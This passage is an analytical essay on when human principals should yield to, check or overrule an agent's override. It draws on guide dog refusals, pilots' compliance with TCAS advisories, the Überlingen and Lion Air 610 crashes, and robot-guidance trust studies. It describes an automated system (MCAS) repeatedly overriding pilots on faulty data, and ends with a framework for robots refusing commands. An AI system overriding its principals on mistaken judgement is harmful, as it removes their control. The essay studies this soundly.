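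If a guide dog stops and the handler finds a barrier or a drop, the stop was probably justified. If the handler finds nothing, the stop is much harder to interpret. The dog may have stopped for a car, for an obstacle that is out of reach or at a different height from the handler's hand, or for no good reason. A diabetic can check an alert dog's warning with a glucose meter, but a blind handler has no such instrument for a car that has already driven on.

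Some handlers found no reason for the dog's refusal, went forward, and tripped off a kerb or fell into a pool. Their search had either missed the hazard or ended too soon. A handler who only reaches out with a hand would not find a kerb or a pool. Touch is therefore most useful when the handler also checks the ground, and when the dog has stopped away from traffic.

Hwang and colleagues also include the death at the underground station among the accidents that can follow an unexplained stop. In the trainer's account, the handler was sure that her train had arrived, told the dog to board, and let go of it as she fell. The account doesn't establish that the dog had stopped. She may have ignored a refusal, the dog may have failed to refuse, or she may have fallen before it could respond. The trainer, who had not supplied the dog, said that it was not to blame. The case shows how dangerous a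 handler's certainty can be, but it is weak evidence about what happens when someone overrules a dog.

### Dogs that go back early

Some handlers never come to trust their dog. Of the 118 dogs in Lloyd and colleagues' 2016 study, 43 went back to the school before retirement age, and the study recorded the main reason for each return.

| Main reason for the return | Dogs |
|---|---|
| Poor behaviour at home or in company | 9 |
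| Distraction by other dogs, or aggression towards them, while working | 6 |
| Limited capacity for work | 3 |
| Poor coping, such as anxiety | 3 |
| Unsuitable walking speed | 3 |
| Problems with specific guiding tasks | 2 |
| The dog's health | 14 |
| The handler's circumstances | 3 |

Behaviour was the reason for 26 of the returns, and 17 of those involved behaviour at work. Only two dogs were returned mainly for problems with specific guiding tasks, a category that includes failing to stop at the edge of the pavement, and there is no separate category for refusals.

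More than two of the 118 dogs may have had poor judgement. Of the 26 dogs returned for behaviour, 24 had more than one problem, and the table gives only the main one. A distracted or anxious dog may also refuse at the wrong times. Handlers also kept some dogs that guided badly. They considered three dogs well matched despite thinking them poor mobility aids, because they had enough sight to compensate or valued the dogs as companions.

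Handlers also kept eight dogs that they considered mismatched. Three handlers had become attached to their first dog and were determined to succeed with it. Another had no earlier dog to compare it with and did not realise that anything was wrong. The other four were thinking about returning their dogs.

Handlers who returned a mismatched dog did so most often after three months, but Lloyd and colleagues warn that a partnership may need six months to a year to improve. A handler who gives up at three months may have recognised a bad guide early, or may not have had time to learn to read a good one. The researchers presume that these handlers had not yet become fully attached to their dogs. If so, attachment may later stop handlers from returning dogs they still have reason to doubt.

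A previous dog can also distort a handler's judgement of a new one. Handlers returned 28 per cent of first dogs, 41 per cent of second dogs and 20 per cent of third dogs. The differences could be due to chance, but Lloyd and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. By the time a first dog retires, its handler may have forgotten how boisterous it once was, and may compare its young successor with the mature dog. After years of practice, the handler would have found the old dog's refusals easy to read, but the same refusal from a new dog might seem like stubbornness.

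### What experienced owners praise and complain about

When Craigon and colleagues asked for an example of pleasing behaviour, owners most often praised their dogs for keeping them safe in traffic. These dogs had stopped quickly or refused to move, sometimes after a repeated command. One owner had twice told the dog to go forward across a main road. The dog refused because a car was indicating, and the owner believed the dog had prevented an accident.

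The owner must have seen or heard the car, or learned about it from someone else, so there was probably a real hazard. But the car might not have hit them, because the driver might have waited. The praise also reflects the researchers' request for a particular situation in which the dog had exceeded expectations. A narrow escape is an obvious answer, and few people would choose a time their dog briefly held them up on an empty street. The answers therefore show how much owners value refusals in traffic, but not how many of those refusals were necessary.

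Inconsistency damaged owners' confidence. Some dogs were unpredictable in traffic, and their owners blamed fear, distraction or being close to home. Craigon and colleagues found that bad behaviour was easier to live with when it was predictable, because the owner could prepare for it. A dog that always stops beside a certain bakery is a nuisance, but its handler soon learns what the stop means. If a dog sometimes ignores moving cars and sometimes balks at parked ones, the handler can't be sure what either response means.

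Owners also disliked it when a dog chose the route without heeding their commands. One said of a dog that did this, "I'd rather he didn't". But the same owners valued dogs that correctly ignored a command to keep them safe. If a dog has headed for a favourite shop several times, its owner has reason to wonder whether the next unexpected turn avoids a hazard or leads to the shop.

Experience helps owners recognise some of these causes. Distraction often began as a pull on the harness. One owner said the dog would pull, wag its tail and speed up when it noticed another dog. This worried the owner at first, but they learned to control the dog by voice. A pull towards something is a useful sign of distraction because a dog that has seen an oncoming car is more likely to stop or back away.

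A dog's decisions can be harder to identify on familiar routes. Hwang and colleagues describe dogs that learn a route so well that their handlers stop giving directions. One dog takes its handler to her brother's back door, about four miles away, almost without a command. Such a dog has fewer commands to refuse, and if it changes course, the handler has to remember the usual route to notice.

### Changing the dog's stopping rule

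Schools teach guide dogs to stop at kerbs and hazards, but handlers differ in which hazards matter to them and can change what their dogs stop for. Hwang and colleagues watched one dog stop at every crack in the pavement, as its handler had trained it to do. Another handler taught her dog to ignore obstacles less than two inches high. Trainers said these preferences depend on the handler's balance, remaining sight and age.

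Both choices fit the yielding threshold. Tripping does more harm to a handler with poor balance, so stopping is worthwhile even when a fall is less likely. A steadier handler loses more from constant interruptions than from an occasional stumble.

The choice also affects what the handler can learn from a stop. Suppose a street has 40 small cracks and two larger obstacles. A dog that stops for everything will stop 42 times, but only two of those stops will be for the larger obstacles. A dog that follows the two-inch rule will stop only for those two. Its handler will step on the 40 cracks without warning, but has accepted that in advance, so by the handler's own standard these are not missed overrides.

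A guide dog takes time to learn a new rule. A man who had worked with six dogs over 33 years wanted his latest one to stop at every crack and tree root. After two weeks together, it still stopped only at kerbs. Until it learned, he could not assume the ground was level just because the dog kept walking.

The change can also go further than the handler intended. One instructor told a handler in Pietrowiak's study that letting a dog cross a low kerb sometimes but not at other times would confuse it. The dog might begin with small mistakes, then make larger ones and eventually stop indicating kerbs altogether. A handler who wants fewer stops therefore needs a rule the dog can follow consistently, and should check that the dog still stops at the kerbs that matter.

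Some handlers take shortcuts without retraining the dog. One woman with some remaining sight had worked with her first dog for six months. She sometimes told it to turn left just before the kerb instead of letting it walk to the edge and stop. She told Hwang and colleagues that she probably shouldn't, but found it more efficient. Her sight makes this less risky than it would be for someone who is totally blind, but each time she does it, she misses a chance to confirm that the dog stops where it should.

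### Pressing on against a refusal

The woman with the two-inch rule also overrules her dog on the New York subway. Some stairways are close to the track, and she has to get around posts and other passengers. When the dog treats the narrow route as unsafe, she sometimes encourages it to continue. She knows guide dog schools teach people never to do this, but she grew up in the city and says she knows the system.

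The handler may know, as the dog cannot, that the only way to the exit runs past the posts. If the dog refuses there every day, she learns little from one more refusal. But she doesn't know where every passenger is standing or whether someone has left a suitcase near the edge. The dog can see these things, and a fall onto the track could kill her. By the reasoning of the yielding threshold, even a small chance that today's refusal concerns something new would justify stopping to check or asking another passenger for help.

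If a handler repeatedly presses on, the dog may also learn that refusing at the platform never works and refuse less often there, including when the danger is real. Hwang and colleagues do not report that this happened, but the same process is how handlers teach dogs to stop at fewer cracks.

She has come to no harm, but that is weak evidence that she is right. The woman who died at the station was also an able traveller who felt sure of her surroundings. Any study of living handlers leaves out those who died because of their confidence, so it makes such confidence look safer than it is.

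### Affection and safety

A strong bond with a dog does not show that its judgement is good. Lloyd, Budge and Stafford (2021), in *Handlers’ Expectations and Perceived Compatibility*, asked 50 New Zealanders to rate their first guide dogs. Of the 45 who could say whether the match had succeeded, 37 said it had and eight said it had not. The table gives each group's average ratings out of ten.

| What the handler rated | Successful match | Mismatch |
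|---|---|---|
| Safety of the dog as a mobility aid | 9.24 | 4.00 |
| Ability to control the dog | 8.78 | 5.00 |
| Satisfaction with the dog as a mobility aid | 9.46 | 5.88 |
| Attachment to the dog | 9.57 | 9.25 |
| Satisfaction with the dog as a companion | 9.38 | 9.00 |

The mismatched handlers thought their dogs were far less safe than well-matched handlers did, but were almost as attached to them. A handler who is asked whether a dog can be trusted should therefore judge its work and set aside their affection for it.

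The safety ratings are only opinions, and the mismatched group is small. Handlers who already considered a match a failure may have rated the dog lower on every aspect of its work. The study also appears to cover the same 50 people as Lloyd and colleagues' work on 118 partnerships, so neither study independently confirms the other. Its ethics approvals date from about 1999, long before electric cars became common, and the dogs faced easier traffic than they would now.

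A more recent study, *An Aid with Soul* (Bender, Matschkowski and colleagues, 2023), found a different pattern. In interviews conducted in German, 19 of the 21 owners considered themselves well matched with their dogs. The other two said their dogs guided them well, but they had preferred their previous dogs, which suggests that a handler can be disappointed in a dog without doubting its work. Two people are too few to overturn the New Zealand result, but together the studies show that satisfaction with a dog can depend on different things for different people.

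Five of the German owners said they felt very secure with their dog, and all five also had a strong bond with it. The bond may have made them feel safe, or reliable guiding may have strengthened the bond. It is also unclear from the interviews whether these owners were actually safer. The researchers did not ask directly about safety, and they acknowledge that dissatisfied owners were less likely to volunteer. They recommend adding a measurable test of mobility, such as an obstacle course.

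### Why interviews cannot show how often dogs are right

Most of these studies leave out the partnerships that failed. Craigon and colleagues spoke only to people who currently had a working dog and had agreed to be contacted for research. The charity Guide Dogs supplied the contact list, funded the study and approved the data for publication. The interviewer took notes instead of recording the calls, so some details may be missing. The 2016 study by Lloyd and colleagues covers failed partnerships better because it includes dogs that had gone back to the school, though it relies on people's memories of them.

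Handlers also tend to excuse their dogs. One woman, who was hit by a drunk driver while with her first dog, told Hwang and colleagues that the accident was partly her own fault and not the dog's. Other handlers also took responsibility for accidents. Some of them may have been right, since a dog cannot stop every car. But if handlers blame themselves whenever a dog fails to protect them and credit the dog whenever they are unharmed, they will overestimate its reliability.

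Blind handlers also can't report what they never learn about. University of Turku's *Assistance dogs interpret needs of the person they assist non-verbally* describes a meeting at which Satama saw an assistance dog crawl away towards another dog after being told to stay on the floor. Its visually impaired owner didn't notice. On the street, a dog might steer around a puddle or towards a dropped sandwich without its handler knowing that it had made a choice.

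A sighted researcher could fill some of these gaps by walking with a team and recording every refusal, along with what was on the road and what the handler did next. Hwang and colleagues filmed four hours of such walks, and Pietrowiak filmed 25 hours. Pietrowiak's camera usually showed the dog and handler from behind or from the side, so counting refusals would need a second camera pointed at the traffic.

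Such a study would measure wrong refusals much better than missed dangers. Suppose researchers spent 360 hours with guide dog teams, the handlers told their dogs to cross ten times an hour, and one command in 1,000 was unsafe (again, the numbers are invented). The researchers would see about four unsafe commands, and even dogs that missed half of all dangers would have a one in 16 chance of refusing all four. But the researchers would also see nearly 3,600 safe commands. If the dogs refused 5 per cent of those, the researchers would see about 180 wrong refusals, enough to estimate the rate well and to see where the dogs tended to make them.

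## Responding while the override is happening

A principal who faces an override can yield to it, check it or insist on the original instruction. Besides the burden included in the earlier arithmetic, checking takes time. A handler at a quiet kerb can listen for a minute or ask a passer-by, but an airline pilot may have five seconds. A check that ends after the last safe moment to yield has the same result as insisting.

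A principal has less need to judge an override immediately if it can undo the effects of deferring. A pilot who climbs 300 feet unnecessarily can descend a minute later, so it makes sense to climb first and check afterwards. Other overrides do more damage the longer they last. If a faulty system keeps pushing an aircraft's nose down, the pilot has to resist first and look for the cause later.

The principal also needs evidence that could be right when the agent is wrong. Two airspeed displays with separate sensors can expose a fault in either sensor, but displays that share a sensor will agree even when it is broken. Evidence from a separate source is also of little use if it is out of date.

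### How TCAS countermands pilots and controllers

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) offers unusually good measurements of these decisions because radar records how pilots respond to its commands. TCAS, which large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry, exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will reach its closest point. A traffic advisory first prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, a spoken command such as "climb" or "level off" with a target vertical speed. According to *Pilots' use of a traffic alert and collision-avoidance system (TCAS 2)*, a report on simulated airline flights, the command comes when the system projects an unsafe approach within 20 to 25 seconds. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate their commands so that one aircraft climbs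 and the other descends.

Air traffic controllers assign airliners their altitudes, so a crew that hears a resolution advisory to "climb" during an assigned descent has to abandon both its own plan and the controller's instruction. Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, requires crews to respond immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

A collision avoidance advisory is strictly a warning, not an override, but the crew must obey it, so a pilot who carries on as before is insisting on their own course against the system's. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* notes that recent installations can carry out the advisory automatically, which makes it a full override.

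The system's calculations assume that the pilot begins to respond within five seconds and then changes vertical speed at 0.25g. In those five seconds the pilot has to hear the command, understand it, decide and move the controls, which leaves almost no time to check it.

### How often pilots follow the advisories

Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, counted one advisory for every 6,567 flight hours over the busiest part of Europe. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years, too rarely to learn from experience how reliable advisories are.

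*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), the fuller report on the same research, used a year of radar data from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. The researchers compared each aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed the advisory required. Of the advisories they could assess, they classed 38 per cent as followed, 24 per cent as followed too weakly, 34 per cent as flown in the opposite direction and the rest as followed too strongly.

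The figure for opposite responses is probably a large overestimate. Most advisories called for the aircraft to level off, typically as it climbed or descended fast towards its assigned altitude. Aircraft that received this advisory during a climb were rising at more than 2,100 feet a minute on average. From that rate, a pilot who responded exactly as TCAS assumes would still be climbing at about 650 feet a minute after eight seconds, and the scoring could count this as an opposite response.

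After other experts raised this problem, Michalski and Drozdowski added a second scoring method. It allows the pilot five seconds to react, gives credit for changing speed at the expected rate, and counts a response as opposite only if the aircraft's vertical speed changed in the wrong direction.

| Response | Original scoring, after 8 seconds | Original scoring, after 12 seconds | Revised scoring, after 8 seconds | Revised scoring, after 12 seconds |
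|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | Counted in other rows | Counted in other rows | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

Most of the improvement between 8 and 12 seconds disappears under the revised scoring, which suggests that many pilots were already complying but their aircraft had not yet reached the required speed. Some advisories had also ended by 12 seconds, so the two sets differ. Michalski and Drozdowski think the original method may overcount opposite responses, but say that only recordings from the aircraft could settle which method is better.

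Under both methods, pilots followed at best only about a third of commands to climb or descend. Their existing plan seems to affect whether they comply. Under the revised scoring, pilots followed 40 per cent of climb advisories if they were already climbing, 25 per cent if they were descending and only two out of 22 if they were flying level. Fifteen of those 22 advisories produced no measurable response.

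Flying against the advisory appeared to bring aircraft closer together. In encounters where the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, four crews followed a descend advisory and cleared the other aircraft by 407 feet on average. Two flew the opposite way and cleared it by 60 feet. The sample is too small to measure the danger precisely, and the figures come from the original scoring, but the difference is consistent with the manoeuvre's purpose of keeping aircraft apart.

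### When not following is reasonable

American radar data help explain why pilots hesitate. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, cite an analysis in which 51 per cent of advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet in altitude, and 12 per cent came during approaches to parallel runways, where aircraft routinely fly side by side. The two groups may overlap. Londner and Moss therefore warn that failing to comply with an advisory does not necessarily make the flight less safe.

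The system can also lack information that the pilot has. Suppose one airliner is climbing quickly to an assigned altitude 1,000 feet below another. The climbing pilot intends to level off there, but TCAS extrapolates from the current climb and predicts a conflict. The pilot has a good reason to think the advisory is unnecessary. But obeying it only means levelling off slightly early, and the planned level-off could still fail if the crew has set the wrong altitude.

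Londner and Moss examined 80,955 encounters that began with a climb or descend advisory. They counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet a minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, a much easier standard than EUROCONTROL's. By this measure, pilots responded 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 29 per cent when the advisory reversed the aircraft's current climb or descent, and 7 per cent when it did so on a parallel approach. Almost all the advisories in that group told a landing aircraft to climb, so obeying would have meant abandoning the landing. The pilot could also often see the other aircraft.

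Pilots most often say they did not comply with an advisory because they could see the other aircraft. *TCAS RA Survey* summarises replies from 3,800 pilots in 90 countries, who gave this reason in 45 per cent of cases. In another 15 per cent, the advisory ended before the pilot could respond, and in 11 per cent the pilot was flying close to the ground. The analysts judged that about 38 per cent of the cases might have been legitimate, but they did not count seeing the other aircraft as a valid reason. Londner and Moss describe a more permissive American rule that lets a crew decline if it has definitely identified the aircraft that triggered the advisory and can ensure safe separation.

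The stricter rule is sound because a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and a distant aircraft's altitude is hard to judge by eye. The other crew may also be about to manoeuvre in response to its own advisory. A brief climb does so little harm compared with a collision that, under the yielding threshold, a pilot should obey even if most advisories are unnecessary. The calculation changes close to the ground, where a descent could cause a crash.

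Pilots may also ignore advisories that matter for safety. Londner and Moss simulated almost four million dangerous encounters with several models of how pilots respond. Collision risk was higher when each encounter had its own estimated response rate than when all climb and descend encounters shared the average. In the model with separate rates, pilots tended to respond less often where responding would have helped more. However, the rates came mostly from safe encounters, and pilots may respond more readily when they can see another aircraft heading for them.

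### Training, displays and automatic responses

In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), airline pilots flew a simulator through busy traffic towards Dallas–Fort Worth while a controller directed them. The researchers urged them to use their best judgement. Pilots complied for 96.6 per cent of an advisory's duration on average, but complied from beginning to end in only 68 per cent of runs, so most lapses must have been short. Volunteers in a simulator know that something is likely to happen, so they may react faster than a crew in the eighth hour of an ordinary working day.

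The experiments tested ways to improve compliance, but changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. Cleveland (2013), in *Improving pilot understanding of TCAS through the traffic situation display*, describes the kinds of features the research group developed, including lines marking the system's alerting boundaries and a predicted safe altitude.

An earlier study, Pritchett and Hansman's *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (1997), had more encouraging results for displays. Twelve people watched for an aircraft straying towards them from a parallel approach, and they generally reacted closer to the time of the automatic alert when the display showed the rule behind it. None of the 12 was an airline pilot, and three had never flown. They were also free to ignore the alert, whereas airline pilots already know they are supposed to obey it, so a better display may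 have had less effect on them.

*Examining an improved pilot training program for TCAS* (Fleming and Pritchett, 2013) compared 18 pilots who had practised with TCAS, a collision avoidance system, in realistic traffic to 16 who had not. The trained pilots began complying with its advisories sooner and manoeuvred less aggressively. Their overall percentage of compliance was not significantly different, but they responded more consistently when the controller's instructions conflicted with the advisory. *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context* also reports that training increased compliance when pilots received conflicting information.

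In *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?*, Pritchett (2014) reports that pilots let the autopilot fly the advisory in 83 per cent of runs. They generally disconnected it when the advisory was confusing and the controller had told them to do something else. Automation increased full compliance overall, but made compliance much worse for crossing climbs, in which an aircraft climbs through the other's altitude. Pilots may have intervened because climbing towards another aircraft looks wrong. Once the danger had passed, some also had trouble remembering which autopilot settings they had been using.

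### Überlingen: a crew that insisted against a correct advisory

The conflict that troubled pilots in the simulator had already led to a collision that killed 71 people. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigator BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision. The timings below also draw on a summary by the aviation journalist Learmount.

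| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly, and they begin to do so |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend; the 757 crew obeys |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev, whose crew continues to descend |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

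The Tupolev crew noticed the contradiction. On the cockpit recording, one pilot points out that the system "says 'climb'" and another answers that the controller is guiding them down. They had to choose between a machine and a human expert with radar, and the human repeated the order. Their manual described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, while other guidance was not to manoeuvre against an advisory.

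But the controller's second order was weak evidence that the advisory was wrong. It repeated a decision made before TCAS commanded a climb, and the controller did not know about either aircraft's advisory. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was to the Tupolev's right when it was on the left. The crew could have taken this error as a sign that the controller's information was unreliable, but they could also have suspected a third aircraft.

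The signs in favour of TCAS were stronger. It had warned of traffic, and the crew then saw another aircraft. After they ignored the command to climb, the danger grew and the command became more urgent, as it should if the threat is real. TCAS also reassesses an encounter every second, while the radar tracking in EUROCONTROL's study updated every four seconds.

Either the controller's plan or TCAS's would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. The Tupolev could have descended beneath a 757 that stayed level, or climbed while the 757 descended. They collided because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS. A principal who insists on overruling a coordinated system therefore gives up its protection and may also move into the path of someone who is following it.

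FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that investigators faulted both the Tupolev crew and air traffic control. EUROCONTROL held that an advisory takes precedence over everything except basics such as avoiding the ground. Such a rule settles the conflict in advance, which matters when a crew has seconds to choose, but crews may still disobey it. In June 2011, according to *TCAS RA Survey*, an experienced business-jet crew over Switzerland followed a controller's order to descend when their advisory was to climb. They passed an airliner 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally.

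### Lion Air 610: a system that overrode its pilots wrongly

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operating as Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had a flight-control function called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wings and the oncoming air, which can make the wings stall, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

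MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, a weakness that Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* lists among the official report's nine contributing factors. On this aircraft the sensor was badly miscalibrated, so MCAS responded to a stall that was not happening. The pilot could stop each stabiliser movement by pressing the electric trim switches on the control column. Five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS could start again if the sensor still gave a high reading. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

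The captain's control column was shaking to warn of a stall, and the displays on the two sides of the cockpit showed different airspeeds and altitudes. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report, describes how the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. Fortune (2018) reports that the pilots kept the aircraft under control for about ten minutes before the final dive.

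The crew had ten minutes, much longer than the 36 seconds at Überlingen, but little time to diagnose the problem. They were bringing the nose back up, searching a checklist and talking to controllers while the alarms continued. Each correction was right, but MCAS could still push the nose down again.

### The crew who landed the same aircraft

A different crew had flown the aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta the day before, with the same faults. According to Aviation Safety Network, the control column began shaking at take-off and a warning showed that the airspeed readings disagreed. The crew decided that the captain's display was unreliable, so the first officer flew. After three automatic nose-down movements, they used the cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor and turned the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

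Both crews had a set of instruments that disagreed with the faulty side, and both saw the nose-down movement return after they corrected it. The important difference was that the first crew connected the movement with the stabiliser and stopped the system from repeating it. They may have had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat. South China Morning Post's *Pilot who hitched a ride saved doomed Boeing 737 MAX 8* cites sources who said that this pilot diagnosed the fault and told the crew how to disable the system. A third pilot who wasn't flying the aircraft would have had more attention to give to the diagnosis.

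Both crews struggled to control the flight path, and no immediate indication linked the movement to the checklist for a runaway stabiliser, according to KNKT findings quoted by AirInsight. It would therefore be unfair to say the second crew missed an obvious clue. The first crew recognised the problem only "eventually". According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, they also failed to record in the aircraft's log that the column had shaken continuously and that they had used the checklist. The next crew therefore had to solve the problem without knowing that anyone had solved it before.

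### Following a robot that has already failed

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) found people trusting a machine too much, whereas the Tupolev crew had trusted one too little. A robot labelled as an emergency guide led each of 26 participants to a meeting room. For half of them, it went to the wrong room first and circled there. While the participant was in the meeting room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and an alarm sounded. The robot then pointed towards an exit the participant had not used, instead of the marked doorway they had come in through.

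All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it get lost. The researchers then tested more obvious failures on 16 other people, in small groups. When the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance, only two of six participants left by the way they had come. Two headed for the dark room, and the other two stayed beside the robot until an experimenter fetched them.

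These participants had independent evidence, because they remembered a door that worked. But they also had some reason to yield. The robot's exit in the main experiment was real, and a robot that takes a poor route to a meeting room might still have a reliable map of the fire exits. Some may also have guessed that university researchers would not let them come to harm. The experiment shows that one recent failure may not stop people from yielding under pressure, but it cannot show how they would behave in a real fire.

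*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) complicates the result. Participants had to escape from a virtual maze and chose whether to use a robot guide in each of two rounds. Poor guidance in the first round cut their reported trust by 53 per cent, and those who trusted the robot less were much less likely to use it again. But they were at a computer, with no smoke around them, and could treat the choice as a puzzle. They also chose deliberately between rounds, whereas the people in the corridor met a robot that was already pointing.

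*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found strong deference in a setting other than an evacuation. Participants briefly saw images and decided whether each showed an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially. The study did not replicate the smoke experiment, and one researcher worked on both, but it suggests that people who are unsure of what they saw may treat mere disagreement as evidence.

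### Signs of a malfunction

The following signs should make a principal more suspicious of an override, but each has an innocent explanation, so none is enough on its own to show that the override is faulty.

| Sign | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An independent source disagrees with the agent | The two sides of the Lion Air cockpit showed different airspeeds | The other source may be out of date, as the controller was at Überlingen |
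| The override returns after the principal has corrected the problem | MCAS pushed the nose down again after each correction | The danger may still be there, as it was when TCAS called for a faster climb |
| Several alarms start together on one side | The captain's column shook while the speed and altitude readings disagreed | Real damage can also set off several alarms |
| The agent has just failed at a related task | The evacuation robot went to the wrong room | The failure may involve a different skill |

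Disagreement is most useful when the principal has a third source to break the tie. An airliner has a standby instrument as well as the captain's and first officer's displays, so a crew can find the one that differs from the other two. The Tupolev crew had only two conflicting commands. Their best guide was a rule about which to obey and knowledge of what the controller could see.

The agent repeated itself in both accidents, so repetition alone doesn't show whether to defer to it. The principal should check whether anything apart from the agent shows that the danger has gone. On Lion Air 610, the first officer's instruments gave no sign of a stall after the captain raised the nose, yet MCAS pushed it down again. At Überlingen, nothing showed that the 757 had moved away. Also, when one broken sensor causes 20 activations, they don't count as 20 separate pieces of evidence for a stall.

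A guide dog handler can use repetition in a similar way if the team is safely on the pavement. If the dog refuses at one spot but walks on willingly from another a few metres away, something at the first spot probably caused the refusal. If it refuses everywhere after a loud noise, fear is a more likely cause. This test is of little use for moving traffic, which may have gone by the time the handler tries again.

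When the signs point to a malfunction, the principal may need to stop the agent from acting as well as reverse what it has done. The Denpasar crew did this with the cutout switches, and could have reconnected the motor if they had been wrong. This can fail if the principal acts too late. In March 2019 the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX with a false sensor reading, also used the cutout switches. According to Ethiopia's preliminary accident report, they then could not turn the stabiliser by hand, which is very hard at high speed. The electric motor came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

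## Whether an explanation helps

MCAS gave no reason for pushing the nose down, so the pilots of Lion Air flight 610 had to infer what it was doing from the aircraft's movements. Guide dog handlers likewise have to infer why a dog has stopped. A machine can give its reason in words, and experiments suggest that hearing it helps a principal judge the override better, but only in some conditions.

### Three effects of an explanation

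An explanation can make the principal resent an override less or think better of the agent. It can make the principal yield more often. It can also help the principal tell justified overrides from wrong ones, which is the only one of these effects that improves calibration.

Suppose an agent makes 100 overrides, half of them justified, and its principal defers to 60 per cent of the justified ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones (the numbers are invented). A persuasive explanation might raise both figures to 80 per cent. The principal would avoid ten more harms but also accept ten more needless interruptions, and would be no better at recognising the agent's mistakes. An informative explanation might raise deference to justified overrides to 80 per cent and cut deference to wrong ones to 40 per cent.

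Persuasion can still be useful. At a kerb, a handler should yield to almost every refusal, so an explanation that simply made people yield would prevent injuries. In the middle of a road, where a needless stop is dangerous, the same explanation could cause injuries. It would also make people yield to a faulty agent as readily as to a sound one.

To find out whether an explanation is informative, researchers have to include overrides that are wrong. Most experiments on cars and robots have left them out.

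### A car that explains its braking

In *Why did my car just do that?* (2014), Koo, Kwac and colleagues studied 64 university students in a driving simulator, split into four groups of 16. They drove a 12-kilometre course of city streets, suburbs and highway, and the car braked by itself when debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. About a second before it braked, a voice told one group what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another group why ("Obstacle ahead"), and a third group both. The fourth group heard no message.

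Drivers felt best when they heard only the reason and worst when they heard both the reason and the announcement. Those who heard a reason, with or without the announcement, rated the car more highly on a scale that combined intelligence, helpfulness, dominance and reliability.

Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, while those who heard both what it was doing and why did so 1.1 times. The drivers who heard both messages drove most steadily, even though they liked what they heard least. Koo and colleagues recommend giving both messages when safety is at stake, and suggest that the reason alone may be best at other times.

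The evidence for giving a reason is weaker than this suggests. Drivers who heard only the reason stayed on the road no better than those who heard nothing. They did better only than drivers who heard the bare announcement, which may have encouraged drivers to leave everything to the car. The messages had no significant effect on the other five driving measures, which included collisions and speeding, so the result for road-edge excursions could be due to chance. The emotion scores are also hard to interpret, because the paper defines higher scores as better feelings but reports the higher average for the message that drivers liked least.

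Koo and colleagues measured how acceptable drivers found the braking and how well they drove afterwards. They did not measure yielding, because the car braked whether or not the driver agreed. They also could not measure whether drivers recognised wrong overrides, because the car braked only for real hazards. Testing that would require a car that sometimes braked needlessly, for a steel plate or a shadow, and a record of when drivers pressed the accelerator to overrule it.

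The timing of a message can matter as well as its content. The University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* describes a driving study in which the car explained its plan before acting, explained it afterwards, gave no explanation or asked for permission. Explanations increased trust only when they came before the car acted. This study also measured attitudes, but an early message has a practical advantage. Like the closing chevrons in an F-16, it gives the principal something to compare with the view ahead while there is still time to act.

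### Robots that give a reason for refusing

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, set out five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts a command:

- it knows how to do what the person asks
- it is physically able to do it
- it can do it now, given its other goals
- its social role obliges it to obey this person
- obeying would not break a rule, such as a rule against causing harm

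When a robot reports which condition failed, the principal knows what to do next. If the robot doesn't know how to do the task, the principal can teach it or find another robot. If it doesn't recognise the principal's authority, a supervisor can give the order. If it believes the action is dangerous, the principal can look for the danger.

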